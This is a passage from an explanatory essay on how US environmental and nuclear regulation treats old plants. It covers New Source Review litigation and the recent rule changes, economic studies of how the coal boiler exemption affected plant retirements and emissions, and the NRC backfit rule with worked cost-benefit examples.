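A year later, in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, the Supreme Court considered whether to use hourly or annual emissions. The Fourth Circuit appeals court had upheld Duke's victory, but for a different reason from Bullock's. It reasoned that because Congress had used one definition of modification for both programmes, the EPA had to measure emissions the same way in both, and the technology standards used hourly rates. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an agency may interpret the same word differently in two programmes with different purposes, and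 that the NSR regulations plainly referred to tons per year.

A repair that lets a boiler run more hours can count as a modification, even if its hourly emissions rate stays the same. Routine repairs are exempt, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether "routine" means routine for the unit or for the industry.

### Who checks the forecast

An annual measure based on projections does not settle what happens when the EPA disbelieves a projection. This question arose at DTE Energy's Monroe plant in Michigan, where DTE overhauled a unit in 2010. The company forecast higher emissions afterwards but attributed the increase to demand, and the 2002 rules allowed it to exclude increases caused by demand. The EPA sued within months. DTE replied that the agency had to wait and see whether emissions actually increased.

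In 2013, the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled for the EPA in its suit against DTE. The court held that the agency could challenge an emissions forecast that broke the rules for making one, because a preconstruction permit would mean little if the agency could act only years after construction. When the case returned to the court in 2017, several years of data showed that emissions had not gone up. A divided panel still allowed the suit to continue, because DTE's legal duty depended on what it should have predicted before construction began. The data also had limited value as evidence, since a company being sued has a reason to keep its emissions down.

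In December 2017 the EPA announced that it would generally not "second-guess" an owner's emissions projection, although the Sixth Circuit had confirmed that the agency could bring cases challenging such projections.

### The trouble with strict and loose triggers

A strict trigger can deter improvements that would reduce pollution. A more efficient turbine gets more electricity out of each ton of coal, but it also makes the plant cheaper to run, so grid operators may use it more. Suppose the invented boiler's hourly emissions fall by 2 percent, to 980 pounds, and its annual operating hours rise from 6,000 to 6,300. Annual emissions rise by 87 tons, more than twice the threshold, so the owner may need a permit even if the extra electricity replaces power from a dirtier plant. EPA records list formal determinations on whether turbine upgrades at three coal plants, including Monroe, counted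 as routine.

Uncertainty adds to the deterrent. If an upgrade would bring its owner a net gain of B, a retrofit would cost R, and the chance that the upgrade ends the exemption is p, the owner will go ahead only if

B > p × R

Suppose an upgrade would gain a plant $5 million, but losing its exemption would mean a $200 million retrofit. A 2.5 percent chance of losing the exemption would be enough to cancel the gain. The American Public Power Association makes a milder complaint in *In Support of Modernizing the New Source Review Program*, that the multi-factor test for routine work does not encourage utilities to use improved parts. The association represents publicly owned utilities, which would save money under a looser test, but the incentive it describes is real.

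A loose trigger removes that deterrent and, with it, the main way the exemption was supposed to end. Parts wear out at different times, so an owner who may replace each of them without consequence can keep the plant, and its exemption, indefinitely. WEPCO's oldest unit would have been 75 years old in 2010. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), the law professors Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz discuss both this danger and the opposite one, that a strict trigger gives owners a reason to leave old plants unimproved.

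The two dangers may apply to different projects. The formula suggests that a strict trigger mostly stops small improvements, for which B is low. If a life extension is valuable enough, the owner may accept the retrofit; otherwise, the owner may close the plant on schedule. Either outcome reduces pollution. The worst case for a strict trigger is a plant that can run for many more years without major work, because its owner can skip the upgrade. Determining how often each of these things happened requires data on actual plants.

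It is hard to write a clear rule that exempts small improvements but covers projects that extend a plant's life. A limit on each project, such as the 20 percent rule, gives owners a reason to divide the work, so the rule would also need a limit on the total over many years. An exemption for efficiency improvements could cover almost any rebuild, because new parts are often more efficient than worn ones.

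### The rules in 2026

The statutory definition is the same as in 1977, but the EPA now applies it more leniently. In September 2025 it reinstated its 2017 policy of not second-guessing owners' emissions projections, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). That month it also dropped a policy under which a long-idle plant could count as new when it restarted. A restart now needs an NSR permit only if it involves a major modification, so an owner can leave a plant idle for years without losing the exemption.

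A 2020 rule also made the emissions calculation more favourable to owners by letting them subtract a project's emission decreases in the first step, where the second step's requirements on timing and proof do not apply. If a project adds 500 tons at one boiler and removes 480 at another, the owner can count an increase of 20 tons and skip the second step. Environmental groups objected that companies would bundle unrelated work into one "project" to get under the threshold. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule on July 28, 2026, but according to Mondaq, the judges left particular uses of it open to challenge, such as counting a decrease that happens long before or after the increase.

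The EPA's best-known recent proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), would let companies build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some building shells, before they have a permit. It would not change which projects need one. The proposal was published in May, and comments closed on June 29. The National Law Review still listed it as a proposal in its account of a rule published on September 25. If the EPA adopts it, waiting for permits will delay projects less, which will slightly weaken the deterrent to upgrades.

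Once a state has issued an NSR permit after public comment and with a chance of judicial review, the September rule bars the EPA and the public from using the plant's separate operating permit to reopen the question of whether the full NSR requirements applied. They can still do so if the owner never obtained an NSR permit.

The New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act (H.R. 161) would change when a modification brings a plant under NSR, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee has sent it to the full House. In February, the American Public Power Association (2026) adopted a resolution that called for a "bright line test" for routine work. Late in the year, Congress passed a much broader permitting bill, which the House approved by 249 votes to 176 (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan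 American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists seven titles, none of which is about the Clean Air Act.

Companies that get the test wrong can still face large fines. In 2026 a federal court in Michigan fined EES Coke Battery, a DTE subsidiary, $100 million for NSR violations. It also held several affiliated companies liable because they had so much control over the plant.

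## What the exemption did to coal plants

When Congress created NSR in 1977, it expected the exemption for old coal plants to run out by itself. Lawmakers assumed a plant had an economic life of about 30 years. At a hearing on the programme, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee said that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". But Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, calculated that over 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. By 2012, more than three-quarters of the country's coal capacity had been in service for over 30 years, and close to a fifth for over 50, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016).

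These ages show that the forecast was wrong, but not that the exemption was the reason, because utilities might have kept their boilers for 50 years under any rules. Attributing the error to the exemption requires an estimate of how long the same boilers would have lasted without it.

Owners had a motive to keep their old coal plants. The 1977 law in effect required a scrubber on every new coal boiler. The EPA estimated that a wet scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. It also increased the boiler's fuel use by about 2 percent. Between 2002 and 2014, getting a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average.

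### Estimates of the effect

Three years later, the same team published its final estimates in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025). They found that the exemption lowered an old boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. It also added about 1,150 hours of operation a year, equal to 48 days of continuous operation.

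Those figures imply that about 4 percent of the boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, and 1.6 percent did with it. If both rates stayed constant, 44 of every 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years without the exemption, and 72 with it.

For the comparison in their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues followed 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, and 542 of them retired in that period. EPA monitors supplied hours of operation and emissions from 1995 onward. A large utility boiler was exempt if its construction began before September 18, 1978. No complete federal list of exempt boilers exists, so the researchers had to trace the construction dates of boilers that entered service between 1981 and 1988 themselves, sometimes by contacting the plant.

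The researchers sorted boilers by their original status, even if a boiler later lost its exemption. Owners tend to modify the boilers most worth keeping, so moving those boilers into the non-exempt group would have made the exempt ones look less durable than they were.

The researchers also had to account for state rules, because an exemption from NSR is worth less to an owner whose state already requires low-sulphur coal or a scrubber. No previous study of this kind had included these rules, so they compiled a history of each state's sulphur limits from the 1970s onward. They left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where they could not reliably match limits to plants. They also accounted for each boiler's age and size, local air quality, the price of sulphur permits, the growth of electricity demand, and the relative prices of gas and coal.

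The results fit the theory. The exemption had less effect in states with strict sulphur limits and in areas that failed national air-quality standards. It had the most effect on the smallest boilers in places with clean air and no other sulphur limit, where it added more than 2,500 hours a year and raised the yearly chance of survival by around 3.5 percentage points.

### From boilers to pollution

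The exemption could raise emissions in three ways: by keeping old boilers open, by making them run more, and by letting them emit more in each hour. Suppose there are N exempt boilers, each running h hours a year. In simplified form, the working paper's calculation is:

extra emissions = (N × Δh + h × ΔN) × (old rate − new rate) + N × h × Δrate

Δh is the extra hours per boiler, ΔN is the number of boilers that would otherwise have closed, and Δrate is the increase in hourly emissions that the exemption allows. The part in brackets counts the boiler-hours that old boilers took over from new ones. These hours add pollution only if the old boilers are dirtier, which they were on average. Exempt boilers emitted 1.03 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel energy, compared with 0.35 pounds for the others.

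The last term is also large. According to the working paper, the exemption raised emissions by 2.05 pounds an hour for each megawatt of capacity, or about 1,560 tons a year for an exempt boiler of average size and operating hours.

The two versions of the research differ a great deal in their estimates of the damage.

| Estimated effect of the exemption | Working paper (2022) | Published article (2025) |
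|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 points (84 percent) | 2.4 points (60 percent) |
| Extra hours of operation a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Damage from extra sulphur dioxide | About $65 billion in 1998, falling to just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

The effects on retirement and hours grew between the two versions, so they cannot explain why the damage estimate shrank so much. In the older version, Bialek and colleagues valued 1.5 million tons of avoided emissions at more than $40,000 a ton. They applied the harm from one additional ton in 2011 to a very large reduction, and warned that this method tends to overstate the total.

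The published figure is the one to use. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues call it conservative, and it covers only sulphur dioxide.

### Problems with the comparison

The simple averages in the working paper show the opposite. Exempt boilers ran for about 6,070 hours a year, compared with about 7,100 for the others. About half of the exempt boilers had retired, compared with 14 percent of the others. But the exempt boilers were also older, averaging 37 years compared with 12. The estimated effect of the exemption therefore appears only after adjusting for age and other differences. This adjustment is hard to check because there were almost no old boilers without the exemption for comparison.

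One remedy is to look only at boilers built shortly before or after the cutoff. Bialek and colleagues tried this with boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, but too few had retired to estimate an effect on survival. Estimating one average effect for all exempt boilers gives 833 extra hours a year in the full sample but none near the cutoff. When the researchers let the effect vary with a boiler's size and location, they found extra hours for small boilers in lightly regulated areas, at less than half the full-sample figure. The direct effect on emission rates mostly disappears.

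The results may be weaker because some boilers near the cutoff are probably in the wrong group, which would blur the difference between the groups. Better technology should also have helped newer boilers last longer, so the full-sample estimate of the exemption's effect on survival may be too low. Still, the check does not confirm the survival effect, which matters most for the argument that grandfathering keeps old plants running.

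### Earlier studies of plant age

Earlier researchers did not have such a detailed record of state rules. Most compared places with strict regulation to places with lenient regulation, and several found older equipment in the strict places.

Maloney and Brady, whose replacement model appears above, found that electricity companies in the 1970s replaced equipment more slowly in states with stricter sulphur rules. They measured strictness by each state's spending on air quality management. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated plant age, regulation and emissions together for 1969 to 1983, since each can affect the others. They too found that regulating new plants more strictly than old ones raised the average age of plants, but the extra age had no significant effect on total emissions.

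Emissions did not respond, perhaps because few boilers with mandatory scrubbers could have been running by 1983. The scrubber requirement applied only to boilers begun after September 1978, and a coal boiler takes years to build. Keeping an old boiler instead of buying a new one therefore made less difference to emissions in those years than it did later.

Stanton (1993) found that plants covered by the new-source rules ran less than exempt ones, which agrees with the later estimates of extra hours. Utilities normally use the plants with the lowest running costs first, and a scrubber adds to those costs.

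According to Bialek and colleagues, Heutel's simulations imply that the exemption from the 1970 standards kept more old boilers in operation and raised their emissions. This is compatible with Heutel's finding, described earlier, that stricter standards for new boilers did not raise emissions, because removing an exemption makes old boilers more expensive to run, while tightening the standard for new ones does not.

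Coysh and colleagues (2020) compared coal plants across countries and found that plants retired later where the rules favoured old plants more. This makes it less likely that the pattern is due to something peculiar to American electricity, although countries differ in many other ways that affect how long plants last.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Becker and Henderson (2000), who studied manufacturing industries including chemicals, found some evidence that exemptions lengthened plant lives. Levinson (1999) found no significant effect on the age of commercial printing and paint-making plants. The owner of a printing press that needs modest pollution controls has less to gain from an exemption than the owner of a coal boiler, so the two results need not conflict.

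Comparing strict and lenient places does not isolate the exemption's effect, because the places can differ in other ways that affect plant closures. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) found that between 1981 and 2002, generating units in counties that failed the national ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. The exemption should have had the opposite effect, since new plants faced the toughest requirements in counties that failed national air standards. Local officials may have pressed for closures, and an owner who closed a plant could sell the right to its emissions to another business.

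Bushnell and Wolfram then considered where a utility could build a replacement plant. It could close a plant in a polluted county and build in a cleaner county nearby, unless much of the rest of the state also failed the standard. Old plants in polluted counties retired later in states where much of the rest of the state failed. For coal plants in a state where every other county failed, the delay was large enough to cancel the higher rate of closure. Bushnell and Wolfram call this evidence only suggestive.

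### When the EPA began to sue

The lawsuits of 1999 and 2000 let researchers study how owners behaved when triggering NSR suddenly became a real risk. Bushnell and Wolfram used plants that already had scrubbers as a control group, since these had little to lose if NSR applied. From 1998 to 2002, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending more than the control group did.

Their fuel efficiency, however, did not measurably decline. The National Coal Council, on the utilities' side, had said in 2000 that NSR was the greatest barrier to better efficiency at existing plants. The data do not support a claim that strong, though five years may be too short for skipped investment to measurably affect fuel use.

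The prospect of a lawsuit also seems to have made some plants cleaner. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) used data on 249 coal plants to estimate how likely the EPA was to sue each one, given its past emissions, investment, age and size. They then tracked monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the older, dirtier plants that entered the federal sulphur market first.

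Emissions fell most at the plants most likely to be sued. If one plant's chance of a lawsuit was 28 percentage points higher than another's, its emissions fell by about 10 percent more in the months before the suits. At the plants the EPA sued, emissions after the suits were about 18 percent lower than before the threat. The researchers repeated the test with false dates for the start of the threat and found no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. Some of the reduction came from burning coal with less sulphur, and some probably from generating less electricity.

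By contrast, Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on emissions in a later version of their research, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, though they again found lower capital spending at vulnerable plants. The two teams compared different plants. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov focused on the oldest and dirtiest and ranked them by their risk of a lawsuit, so they were better able to detect a response limited to the plants most likely to be sued.

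The settlements had a larger effect than the threat. About a third of the American coal fleet eventually came under consent decrees (settlements that a court can enforce), and *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (Krumholz, 2019) found that these decrees greatly reduced pollution. The trigger could therefore end exemptions on a large scale, but the government had hardly used it for some twenty years before then.

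### Other reasons old plants survived or closed

How much the exemption discouraged replacement depends on what would have replaced the old plants. Bushnell and Wolfram note that almost every large plant built from 1998 until their data ended in 2003 burned natural gas, which needs no scrubber. Gas plants were cheaper to build, and a new design had made them much more efficient. The price of a scrubber on a new coal boiler was therefore unlikely to deter a utility from closing an old one in 2000, but the exemption still saved the utility money by not requiring a scrubber on the old boiler.

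Gas plants also provide a rough comparison for plant lifetimes. Pollution controls cost much less at a new gas plant than at a new coal plant, so an exemption should do less to keep old gas plants open. Gas units retired at an average age of around 35 from 1970 onward, while the average retirement age of coal units increased after 1990. Bushnell and Wolfram warn that this comparison works only if the two kinds of plant were alike in every other relevant way, which they were not.

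Stavins pointed out that price regulation should also have weakened the effect. Bushnell and Wolfram give two reasons why the exemption could matter anyway. Regulators adjusted prices only occasionally, so between adjustments a utility gained by running its cheapest plants. Regulators may also have set returns too low, which made utilities reluctant to invest in anything new.

Other pollution rules gradually narrowed the advantage. From 1995, the largest old boilers had to hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide, and many owners found it worthwhile to burn cleaner coal or install a scrubber despite the exemption. In the working paper, the exemption's effect on emission rates shrinks over the years.

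The exemption's effect on hours was fairly steady at about 1,000 a year until around 2010, then became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By then, gas prices had fallen and new environmental rules were on the way. The economists Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack attribute later coal retirements mainly to gas prices and electricity demand. The exemption therefore explains more about why old boilers were still open in 2000 than about which ones closed in the 2010s.

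### Whether Congress could have done better

The damage estimates compare what happened with a world in which NSR applied to every boiler from the start. That may never have been politically possible, because the coal-state committee chairmen whom Oren describes would have resisted it. In a talk reported by Harvey (2016), even Richard Revesz, a leading critic of the exemption and a co-author of both versions of the boiler study, accepted that exemptions serve a political purpose.

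If the only realistic alternative was no NSR at all, the $2.5 billion does not measure the loss from including the exemption. Without NSR, new boilers could have operated without scrubbers, and the old ones would have been no cleaner. The comparison would then depend on whether the pollution that scrubbers removed at new boilers outweighed the pollution from old boilers that stayed open longer. Neither version of the study estimates that.

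But Congress had more than two options. In 1990 it imposed sulphur limits on old boilers through a market in permits. It could also have given the exemption an end date. If lawmakers in 1977 really believed that plants lasted 30 years, they would have expected an exemption that expired after 30 years to cost almost nothing.

The EPA took decades to act against owners who rebuilt their plants without permits, so it might have struggled just as much to enforce a law that required hundreds of expensive retrofits at once. The later settlements show that the government could force existing plants to clean up, but it did so plant by plant and long after the pollution had done its harm.

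Governments can also waive limits on existing plants after they take effect. The Trump administration has exempted coal plants from pollution limits to keep them open longer, according to Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026), which cites an E&E News report that air pollution from coal plants rose sharply in 2025. The exemptions don't change the rules for new plants. States must still meet national air-quality standards, so they may have to compensate by tightening limits on other businesses or demanding reductions from upwind states.

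## The nuclear backfit rule

The backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, protects reactor owners by limiting when the NRC may order changes. Unlike the owner of an old coal plant, a reactor owner cannot stay under the old requirements just by leaving the plant unmodified.

The NRC's guidelines, NUREG-1409, call backfitting "an inherent part of the regulatory process". Owners can therefore expect new requirements from time to time, but only after the agency has formally justified them.

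### What counts as a backfit

The current rule, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended regulation. A new staff interpretation of an existing regulation also counts if it differs from the staff's earlier position. Otherwise the NRC could avoid the rule by reinterpreting its regulations. Under NSR, by contrast, the EPA could argue for a strict meaning of "routine" without first showing that the results were worth the cost.

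A requirement is new if it appears after a date that depends on the plant. For a plant with an operating licence, that is the date the NRC issued the licence. For a plant under construction with a permit issued after October 21, 1985, it is the date of the permit, so the NRC cannot freely change its requirements during construction. Approved reactor designs also have protection, so a company can build a new reactor to an approved design and keep much of what the NRC settled when it approved the design.

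The rule doesn't end this protection when an owner modifies a plant. Section 50.59 determines which modifications need NRC approval in advance. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the review considers whether a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Replacing a large component may need approval, but it doesn't put the rest of the plant under current rules. The backfit rule therefore deters upgrades much less than NSR does.

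### The two findings

Unless an exception applies, the NRC must carry out a documented analysis before it requires a backfit, and must conclude that:

1. the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security; and
2. the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that facility.

A safety upgrade can fail the first test even when its benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a $50,000 valve would prevent $200,000 of expected harm over a plant's remaining life. If the plant is already very safe, the NRC may be unable to call the improvement substantial.

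In its analysis, the NRC considers the price of equipment, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, the radiation plant employees would receive, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so less safe in some other way. It also considers whether the plant's type, design or age makes the backfit less relevant or practical. An old plant can therefore avoid a requirement that a newer one has to meet, but the agency must first examine the plant's circumstances.

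Once a reactor has its licence, the NRC has to justify any further demands, so in Huber's terms the reactor moves from screening to something closer to standard setting.

### When cost does not count

The NRC can skip both findings in three situations:

- The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments.
- The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection of the public.
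- The NRC is defining, or redefining, what level of protection is adequate.

The agency still has to document its reasons, though it can act first and write them up afterwards if the matter is urgent.

The Commission must order any backfit a plant needs to provide adequate protection, whatever it costs. Owners can ordinarily choose among methods that would achieve this. If the Commission has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost as long as the plant ends up with adequate protection.

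This division between adequate protection and further improvement came after a long dispute. Nuclear regulators adopted a backfit rule in 1970 but rarely used it. The NRC replaced it in 1985, and a federal court rejected the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The agency published a rewritten rule on June 6, 1988, which survived another court challenge. The current rule still reflects the 1985 version in that it does not require the two findings for backfits the NRC imposed before October 21, 1985.

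Because of the exceptions, the same change to a plant may or may not have to pass the cost test, depending on how the NRC classifies it. Suppose a regulation requires a plant's pumps to survive a flood, and for 20 years NRC staff have accepted pumps on a raised floor. Staff now want watertight doors. If they have changed their view of what the regulation requires, the doors are a backfit and need both findings. If they conclude that the floor was always too low to meet the regulation, the doors fall under the compliance exception and do not have to pass the cost test.

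Adequate protection is also a matter of judgment, because the rule does not define it with a number. The Commission can raise the level it considers adequate after an accident or a new discovery, and order every plant to meet it without a cost test.

### Working the cost test

The main benefit of a nuclear retrofit is usually a smaller chance of a serious accident. A basic calculation is:

benefit = accident frequency avoided × population dose × dollar value per person-rem × remaining years

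A rem is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the biological harm that different kinds of radiation do. A person-rem is a unit of total dose to a population. The total is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people each receive 1 rem or 100,000 people each receive 0.01 rem. Valuing the two cases equally assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which scientists call the linear no-threshold model.

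In an invented example, a retrofit reduces the frequency of a severe accident from 3 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million person-rem, and the regulator values each person-rem avoided at $5,000. The expected yearly benefit is:

0.00002 × 5,000,000 × $5,000 = $500,000

The retrofit costs $9 million and yields benefits worth $500,000 a year. If future benefits are not discounted, it pays for itself after 18 years. If the new equipment also costs $100,000 a year to maintain, the net benefit falls to $400,000 a year and the retrofit takes 22.5 years to pay for itself.

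Discounting makes the test harder to pass. At an interest rate of r, a yearly benefit of B over L years is worth B × (1 − e^(−rL)) / r today. Leaving out maintenance, the benefits in the example are:

| Remaining life | No discounting | Discounted at 3 percent | Discounted at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $20.0 million | $11.6 million | $6.7 million |
| 20 years | $10.0 million | $7.5 million | $5.4 million |
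| 10 years | $5.0 million | $4.3 million | $3.6 million |

Without discounting, the $9 million retrofit passes if the plant has 20 years left to run. At a 3 percent discount rate, it passes only if the plant has about 26 years left, and at 7 percent it would fail even if the plant ran forever.

The result also depends on where the plant is and what the analysts count. A reactor with few people living nearby has a lower population dose, so the same retrofit is worth less there. An accident can also contaminate land and force people to leave their homes. If that damage came to $50 billion, counting it would add $1 million a year to the retrofit's benefit in the example, twice the value of the avoided radiation dose. The retrofit would then pass easily with 10 years left, at any of the three discount rates. The rule's list of factors does not name evacuation or lost land, but the NRC may consider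 any relevant information.

### Why a short remaining life matters

A retrofit that protects people for 40 years is worth more than one that protects them for 10. The cost test therefore favours old plants even if they are just as dangerous as newer ones. Retrofitting an old plant may also cost more, for the reasons that apply to coal plants. Including the same equipment in the design of a new reactor might cost $3 million, instead of $9 million as a retrofit, and the equipment would protect people for decades.

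This is reasonable if the old plant closes on schedule. But Congress expected old coal plants to close within about 30 years, and many ran much longer. Reactor owners can also renew their licences, so a plant may run for longer than the years left on its current licence.

Suppose the reactor in the example has 10 years left on its licence, and analysts count only those years. Without discounting, the retrofit is worth $5 million and fails. Ten years later the owner obtains another 10 years, the NRC repeats the calculation, and the retrofit fails again. Over the full 20 years, it would have been worth $10 million and passed. A plant can therefore go without a worthwhile improvement for its whole life because each analysis counts only the years left on the current licence.

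Analysts can avoid this by estimating how long the plant will probably run. If it will run for 10 years and has a 50 percent chance of running for another 10, its expected life is 15 years and the expected benefit is $7.5 million. That still isn't enough to justify a $9 million retrofit, but a 90 percent chance would raise the expected benefit to $9.5 million, which is enough.

### After Fukushima

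After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC issued some orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that they were worth their cost. But filtered vents failed the cost test. These vents would let operators relieve pressure inside the containment (the strong, sealed structure around the reactor) while a filter traps much of the radioactive material before it escapes.

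Filters are hard to justify under this kind of test because they help only after an accident is well under way. In the formula, a filter reduces the population dose but not the frequency of accidents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a severe accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and a filter would cut the dose from 5 million person-rem to 1 million. At $5,000 per person-rem, the filter is worth $200,000 a year, or $4 million over 20 years. Even though it removes 80 percent of the dose, it would fail the test if it cost more than that.

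Engineers have little data on severe accidents, so the frequency in this calculation is uncertain. If the true chance is 5 in 100,000, the filter is worth $20 million. A retrofit can fail the cost test on one reasonable estimate and pass it on another. An order that the Commission considers necessary for adequate protection does not depend on this calculation, but the Commission must still judge how much risk is acceptable.

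### Arguments for and against the rule

The argument for the rule is that it provides stability and gives priority to the changes that matter most. Under the NRC's guidelines, the backfit process should provide order, discipline and predictability and make the best use of the agency's and the owners' resources. An owner can then invest in a plant with some confidence that regulators will not keep changing their demands.

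Safety projects at a plant compete for the same engineers and maintenance shutdowns. If the NRC ordered every improvement its staff could think of, minor projects could delay important ones. The rule therefore requires the agency to consider how a backfit fits with other regulatory work at the plant. Retrofits can also expose workers to radiation during installation, and complicated equipment can fail in new ways.

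The backfit rule makes inaction the default when the evidence is poor, because the NRC has to show that a backfit is worthwhile. The accidents that matter most are the ones for which it has the least data. The NRC also has to consider its own workload, so a staff shortage gives it another reason not to require a backfit, even though the danger to people near the plant is the same.

The requirement of a *substantial* increase in safety can also exclude retrofits that might each be too minor to qualify, even if ten of them together would reduce the risk by a large amount. The NRC could analyse them as a package, but only if someone thought to consider them together. Some countries review the whole plant at regular intervals, which makes it easier to assess small improvements together.

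These objections concern improvements beyond adequate protection, because the rule does not let old plants fall below that level to save money. The exemption is more dangerous the lower the NRC sets the level, because the cost test then decides more of what protects the public. If the level is high, the old plants lack only expensive refinements.

### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadline for final rules as 18 months after the order, or November 23, 2026.

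The revision does not appear to have changed the backfit rule by early November. On July 17, the rule still had the wording of its last amendment, from July 2024. In September the NRC proposed a set of changes that probably includes backfitting. One aim of the proposal, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), is to update "how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities". This describes what the backfit rule does, but not whether the changes would make it easier or harder for the agency to order a retrofit.

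The September proposal is behind schedule; in March, the NRC was planning to publish it on June 5. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the date for the final version, which is four months after the deadline.

The NRC has finished other parts of the revision. In October it approved a rule that helps applicants use data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls this the first major reactor rule completed under the order. On November 3 the NRC published a rule on contested licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

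Another proposal, from July, would end the NRC's power to order changes to certified designs for the purpose of making plants more standardised. POWER connects this to a part of the executive order that seeks to restrict design changes once construction has begun.

The July and September proposals would also make several kinds of approval last longer:

| Approval | Present term | Proposed term |
|---|---|---|
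| Standard design approval | Fixed expiry date | No expiry date |
| Early site permit | Up to 20 years, renewable | No expiry date, but the holder must update time-sensitive information to rely on it after 20 years |
| Manufacturing licence | Up to 15 years | Up to 40 years |
| Renewed operating licence | Up to 20 years | Up to 40 years |

An expiry date gives regulators an occasion to review an old approval, somewhat as a sunset clause does. Without one, the NRC depends more on its power to intervene while the approval is in force. The agency defends the longer manufacturing licences by saying it could still impose new requirements if a safety problem emerged. For operating plants, a longer renewal could also strengthen the case for retrofits, because analysts could count the benefits over more licensed years.

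Many of the proposed changes are optional. An owner could, for example, use a newer method of safety analysis or keep the existing one. Because the backfit rule restricts only what the NRC can force on a plant, the owner of an old plant could adopt looser requirements as they become available while keeping the plant's protection against stricter ones.

On July 1 the NRC also proposed a rule on radiation protection. According to POWER, it would drop the standard that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" but keep the numerical dose limits. In principle, that standard can become more demanding at old and new plants alike as better methods of protection become affordable. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh objecting to such an "open ended" expectation. A fixed limit is more predictable,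 but the NRC would have to change the regulation to tighten it, and an owner could then invoke the backfit rule.

If the NRC relaxes enough requirements for new reactors, the gap between old and new plants will narrow without any retrofits. New reactors would cost less to build, which would weaken the new source bias. The effect on public safety would depend on how much protection the relaxed requirements had provided and on whether cheaper new reactors replaced old ones or added to them.

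## Rising reactor costs and longer-lived old plants

Building nuclear reactors in the United States became several times more expensive between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, and utilities stopped ordering them. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blame the increase on regulatory ratcheting, in which an agency keeps adding requirements and seldom removes any. Many older reactors are still running, and if the critics are right, the country relies on them because of strict safety rules for new reactors.

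### How changing rules raised costs

The best-known account of rising reactor costs is *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, by the physicist Bernard Cohen (1990). Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million. Plants of the same size finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion, although consumer prices had only slightly more than doubled.

Plants cost more partly because they became bigger and more complicated. Cohen cites an estimate that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent.

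Changing the rules during construction, which Cohen calls "regulatory turbulence", cost even more. A new rule might require a large piece of equipment in a room whose walls were already standing, so engineers had to redraw the plans and move pipes and cables. Sometimes crews had to chip out concrete they had already poured. Some builders added features that no rule required, in case a later one did.

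Small problems also took longer to fix. If a pipe got in the way of a valve, a construction supervisor would once have moved the pipe a few inches. Under the newer procedures, the supervisor had to ask the engineering office, and the welders waited while it recalculated how the pipe would behave in an earthquake.

Delay was expensive because utilities borrowed to build. At 15 percent interest, a salary paid 12 years before a plant opens costs about five times as much by opening day. A finished plant that stood idle typically cost its owner more than $1 million a day.

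### How much of the rise regulation explains

Cohen concludes that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a plant, adjusted for inflation. He reasons that the basic cost doubled, and that it doubled again because construction time grew from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980.

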